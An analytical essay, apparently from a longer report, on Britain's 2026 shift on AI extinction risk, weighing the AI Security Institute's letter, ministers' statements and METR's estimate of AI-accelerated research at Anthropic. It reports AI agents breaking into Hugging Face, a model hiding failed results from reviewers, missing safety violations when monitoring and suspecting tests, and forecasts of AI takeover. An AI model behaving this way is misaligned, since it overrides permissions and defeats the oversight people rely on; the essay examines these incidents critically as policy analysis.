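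The Royal Society mathematicians' letter shows more clearly that serious concern exists without a commercial motive, because its organisers excluded people with ties to the industry. Mathematicians have also watched AI overtake them at much of their own work, so they can judge that part of its progress. But the signatories are not specialists in how a superintelligent system would behave, and other mathematicians disagree with them. Klainerman thinks predictions of imminent extinction are irresponsible and doubts that AI will soon drive its own improvement. He argues that present systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is very different from a self-sustaining process. His argument counts against a sudden leap to superintelligence, but Irving's four skills could become dangerous even if humans continued to direct the research.

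Political motives and social pressure can also affect what people say. Irving wants a pause and MIRI wants governments to stop superintelligence, so both have reason to emphasise alarming figures, while opponents of regulation have reason to play them down. One researcher who discussed Bensinger's survey had noticed himself giving unusually low probabilities for rapid AI progress to people he thought a high number would put off. If many specialists did this, their public estimates would be too low. But three earlier anonymous surveys, which should have removed most of the social pressure, produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

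Wilkins asks why Christiano would help run OpenAI's foundation if he believes that the company's technology could kill most people. Christiano says he can reduce the risk from there. This would make sense if he sincerely believes that OpenAI will continue with or without him, though someone else with the same belief could resign and warn the public. Neither choice is much evidence for or against the risk estimate behind it.

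## The British government's change of position in 2026

In July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought it took a lot of argument to get from such incidents to human extinction. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", and two days later the press reported that Narayan was worried about extinction too. Burnham's warning drew on a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), who had reached a more cautious conclusion than he did.

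### Narayan's view in September

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, had already written to Narayan, whose new role let him attend cabinet. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked for the government's assessment of the break-in and whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

On 28 September, at the Labour Party's conference in Liverpool, a journalist asked Narayan about Jacob Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He replied that when people in AI companies say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). He thought the risks had grown and that testing alone was "clearly insufficient". But he was "much more focused" on cyber attacks. He was also concerned about biological and chemical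 weapons, and about models that go beyond what people have asked them to do. He said the "logical loops you have to jump through" to make this last danger an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

This is an informal version of Joseph Carlsmith's argument from six premises. Carlsmith still estimated the risk at 5%, so a long list of steps doesn't make a danger negligible. Narayan didn't list his steps or say how likely each one was. He may also have been describing how he divides his time. A minister can reasonably spend most of his time on attacks that are already happening, even if he thinks extinction is a real possibility.

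### The October measures

Two weeks later the government announced new defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In two pilots, officials had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and they would now expand this work. The AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could help protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, and look at how to identify and report near misses.

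Most of these were promises to examine something. But the announcement also defined loss of control, which Narayan had not done when Parliament asked for a definition in February. The definition covers cases "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" and doesn't require control to be hard to regain. The Hugging Face break-in would count, and so might an agent that briefly hid a single action from its operator. A low threshold makes sense for reporting near misses, because regulators want to hear about small failures. It also means that when British officials talk about loss of control, they may not mean anything like disempowerment.

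Narayan advised AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Following this advice would not have prevented the incidents he had described to Parliament in September, because they all happened before release.

### The letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is four pages long. De Zoete is the institute's director and Burnikell its director of research, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). Downing Street published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request.

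The institute is a government body that relies on AI companies' cooperation, so it has reasons to choose its words carefully. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described it as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this speeds up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of their examples. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

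Both figures come from the companies, and neither directly measures progress. OpenAI's measures how much the company uses its agents. If OpenAI halved the price it puts on that usage, the figure would halve even though the agents had done the same work. Anthropic's depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of work, and on whether AI leads the hard parts or the routine ones. Still, the definition alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless it changed during that time.

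The institute also has evidence from its own research. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's earlier finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months by about 5.3. This is good evidence that one dangerous ability is improving at an increasing rate, but it doesn't show that AI's own contribution to research is the cause.

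The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

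The directors said that methods to guarantee good behaviour are missing, but existing methods could still work nearly all the time. That is less reassuring when agents do many tasks. If they behave as intended in 99.9% of a million tasks a day, they misbehave in 1,000 of them. The lack of evidence that the techniques will work on stronger systems is not evidence that they will fail, because nobody can test them on systems that don't exist yet.

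Faisal also reports worrying results from the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November, though these may come from a separate document. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. The missed violations matter because people will depend more on AI to check the research as AI does more of it.

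The letter combines the two arguments. If AI does more of the work of developing AI, development could speed up while "the ability to monitor those systems weakens". De Zoete and Burnikell "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that "on the current course" AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, "with potentially significant consequences for harm".

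"On the current course" makes this judgement conditional, and better safety research or a slower pace could change it. "Could" gives no minimum probability. The directors call the consequences "potentially significant", which is a mild phrase for human extinction and would also fit a series of serious cyber attacks. A gap between capabilities and oversight would not have to end in disaster, since people already use many systems that nobody fully oversees.

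The directors go on to warn that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way". This may be their most important sentence for policy. Recent experience supports the warning, although it could also be a convenient argument for someone who wants to keep predicting an acceleration that nobody can see. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up from about October 2025, but it published that finding in November 2026, more than a year later.

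### What Burnham and the newspapers added

Burnham read the letter's main conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. His own warning in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) has no such qualification. He says the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point because AI is advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control".

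According to The Straits Times, the letter describes recursive self-improvement as happening without human *involvement*, and the directors thought the prospect of it had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham spoke of systems that build themselves without human *control*. Recursive self-improvement makes control harder, but it isn't the same as losing control. A company could let AI do all its research and still inspect the results and stop the work when it wanted to. People could also take part at every stage but understand too little to control any of it.

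Burnham's office also wrote that models were improving "much faster than anyone expected". Most forecasters have underestimated progress, but the AI Futures Project had described very fast progress in *AI 2027*.

Burnham connected his warning to a recent cyber attack that had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. He said investigations were continuing but that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Self reported that he had "confirmed" their use. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If these figures are right, they are evidence of growing misuse. They give little support to the letter's main conclusion, because an attacker whose AI tool does what he wants has not lost control of it.

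Press reports made some of the claims stronger. Faisal wrote that oversight "may already be losing the race", while the directors wrote only that this could happen on the current course. Woollacott's headline has AI operating without human control "soon", but neither Burnham nor the directors gave a date.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had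 between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

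METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the guess implies that AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and that the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.3 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), the blogger invertedpassion points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. METR reached its own conclusions, which reduces this concern but doesn't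 remove it, since Anthropic supplied the data. News reports also dropped some of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that the company is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that summary doesn't mention that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the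 two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A company would therefore need four to nine times as much labour to find methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelve times.

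Their answer is close to Cotra's, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their own work, and her estimate depends on the square-root assumption. Under that assumption, each further doubling of the pace would take another fourfold increase in labour, unless the company also had more computing power for experiments.

AI could greatly speed up researchers' work without replacing them. Most of the work in an AI company doesn't involve coming up with new ideas. Invertedpassion describes how companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, such as one for a company buyout, with its documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Invertedpassion also describes how AI can help build these simulations, for instance by interviewing the human expert. Work like this could speed up progress while people still supply the new ideas. Recursive self-improvement with no human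 involvement would need AI to supply those ideas too. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI can do this. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

People who accept that AI speeds up AI development still disagree about whether the gains will compound. The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews in which this was the main point of dispute. Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

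If progress stays at twice its old rate, three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate instead doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times the old one, the same three years will bring fourteen years' worth. METR's measurements cover about one year and fit both patterns. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that METR's findings led many people to reconsider their forecasts, and that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

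AI progress can be fast without yet causing a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its separate threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

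So the letter's claim that AI is accelerating AI development is well supported. Its claim that progress without human involvement has come closer is plausible. Burnham's tipping point depends on compounding, and there is still little evidence for that.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't wish to be alarmist. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree what he calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four guardrails:

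- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and is offering the AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

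The first guardrail is hard to reconcile with the letter. If no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend, a strict reading of the guardrail would rule out every advanced model now in use, while a loose reading that only requires developers to do their best would change little. The compact's value will therefore depend on what evidence of control it requires before a developer may go further. The guardrails also set no limit on AI developing AI, although that is the danger Burnham described. Dario Amodei, whom Burnham had telephoned two days earlier, has proposed a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

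The American government may be the largest obstacle to Burnham's proposal. Ahmed reported in September that President Trump had called talk of AI risks a hoax and had warned that controlling the pace of American research would give China a significant advantage. The White House had also reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. These statements came two months before Burnham's proposal. The G20 works by consensus, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

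Trump's argument about China applies most strongly to a country that slows down alone. An international agreement is meant to address this problem, but each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Burnham's third guardrail would help with this if independent experts could inspect work inside companies before release, as METR did at Anthropic. Such inspections would be much harder in China. Burnham had told the United Nations in September that Britain could act as an honest broker between competing national interests.

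Timing is another difficulty, because the G20's leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. The AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the previous summit, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. If Christiano's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, even a successful compact could come too late. If the gains from using AI in research don't compound, there may be enough time to negotiate one properly.

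### Narayan in December

On 2 December Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reported that Narayan had "suggested he is worried" about the possibility. "Suggested" is Lynch's word, and it may mean that Narayan agreed when asked rather than raising the worry himself. Four days later the headline of Powell (2026), *Ai Apocalypse*, reported him as saying he was "incredibly worried". This is the strongest wording attributed to him, but the article comes from a minor website, and a headline is weak evidence of exactly what worried him.

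The December reports don't necessarily contradict what Narayan said in September. Someone can think that extinction would require a long series of failures and still be very worried about it, because the consequences would be so severe. But his emphasis had clearly changed, since in September he had used that point to explain why he was concentrating on other dangers. It is not clear whether the AISI's letter changed his mind about the probability or he was following the prime minister's lead.

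On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This adds to the evidence that AI is getting better at work useful for hacking, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost control of the models.

### 2023 and 2026 compared

The table compares the Government Office for Science's 2023 paper with the AISI's letter.

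| | October 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The evidence is too thin to rule out an existential threat, which many experts think "highly unlikely" | Capabilities "could" advance faster than oversight and control |
| Route | AI outpaces safeguards, gains control of critical systems and avoids being switched off | AI does more of the work of developing AI, while people become less able to monitor it |
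| Timing | No date for a catastrophe; experts' dates for AGI run from 2025 to never | No date, but progress "could now move extremely quickly" |
| Confidence | No rating | "Highly uncertain" |
| Evidence | Published research and more than 50 experts | The institute's own research and figures from AI companies |

The directors' 2026 letter doesn't overturn the advisers' 2023 judgement, because the two are about the likelihood of different events. The advisers were writing about extinction or the collapse of society, and the directors about a gap between what AI can do and what people can oversee. Oversight could fall behind without anyone dying, so an official could accept the whole letter and still think extinction highly unlikely.

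The change in route is mostly in emphasis. One of the 2023 scenarios already included recursive self-improvement as something some researchers feared, and "outpace mitigations" was one of the advisers' three conditions. The directors now describe how AI could meet that condition and have some evidence that the process has started. They say less about the other two conditions, control of critical systems and resistance to shutdown, although the incidents of summer 2026 are relevant to both.

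The advisers of 2023 reported other people's opinions without saying how far they shared them or how sure they were. The letter is an improvement because De Zoete and Burnikell give their own view and say that they hold it with high uncertainty. The evidence is also better, because by 2026 officials could test systems that experts could only imagine in 2023. But this evidence depends heavily on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the letter's figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

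Prime ministers' tone has changed more than officials' conclusions. In 2023 Rishi Sunak said humanity could lose control of AI only in the most unlikely and extreme cases, and told people not to lose sleep over it. Burnham presents loss of control as where AI development is heading.

Neither prime minister gave a probability of extinction by AI, and the British government does not appear to have published one between the strategy of 2021 and the letter of November 2026. None of the press coverage quoted here mentions such a figure in the letter, though one from the AISI would have made headlines. The closest an official publication comes is a House of Lords committee's judgement in February 2024 that existential risks were "highly likely" not to appear within a decade. That committee speaks for Parliament rather than the government.
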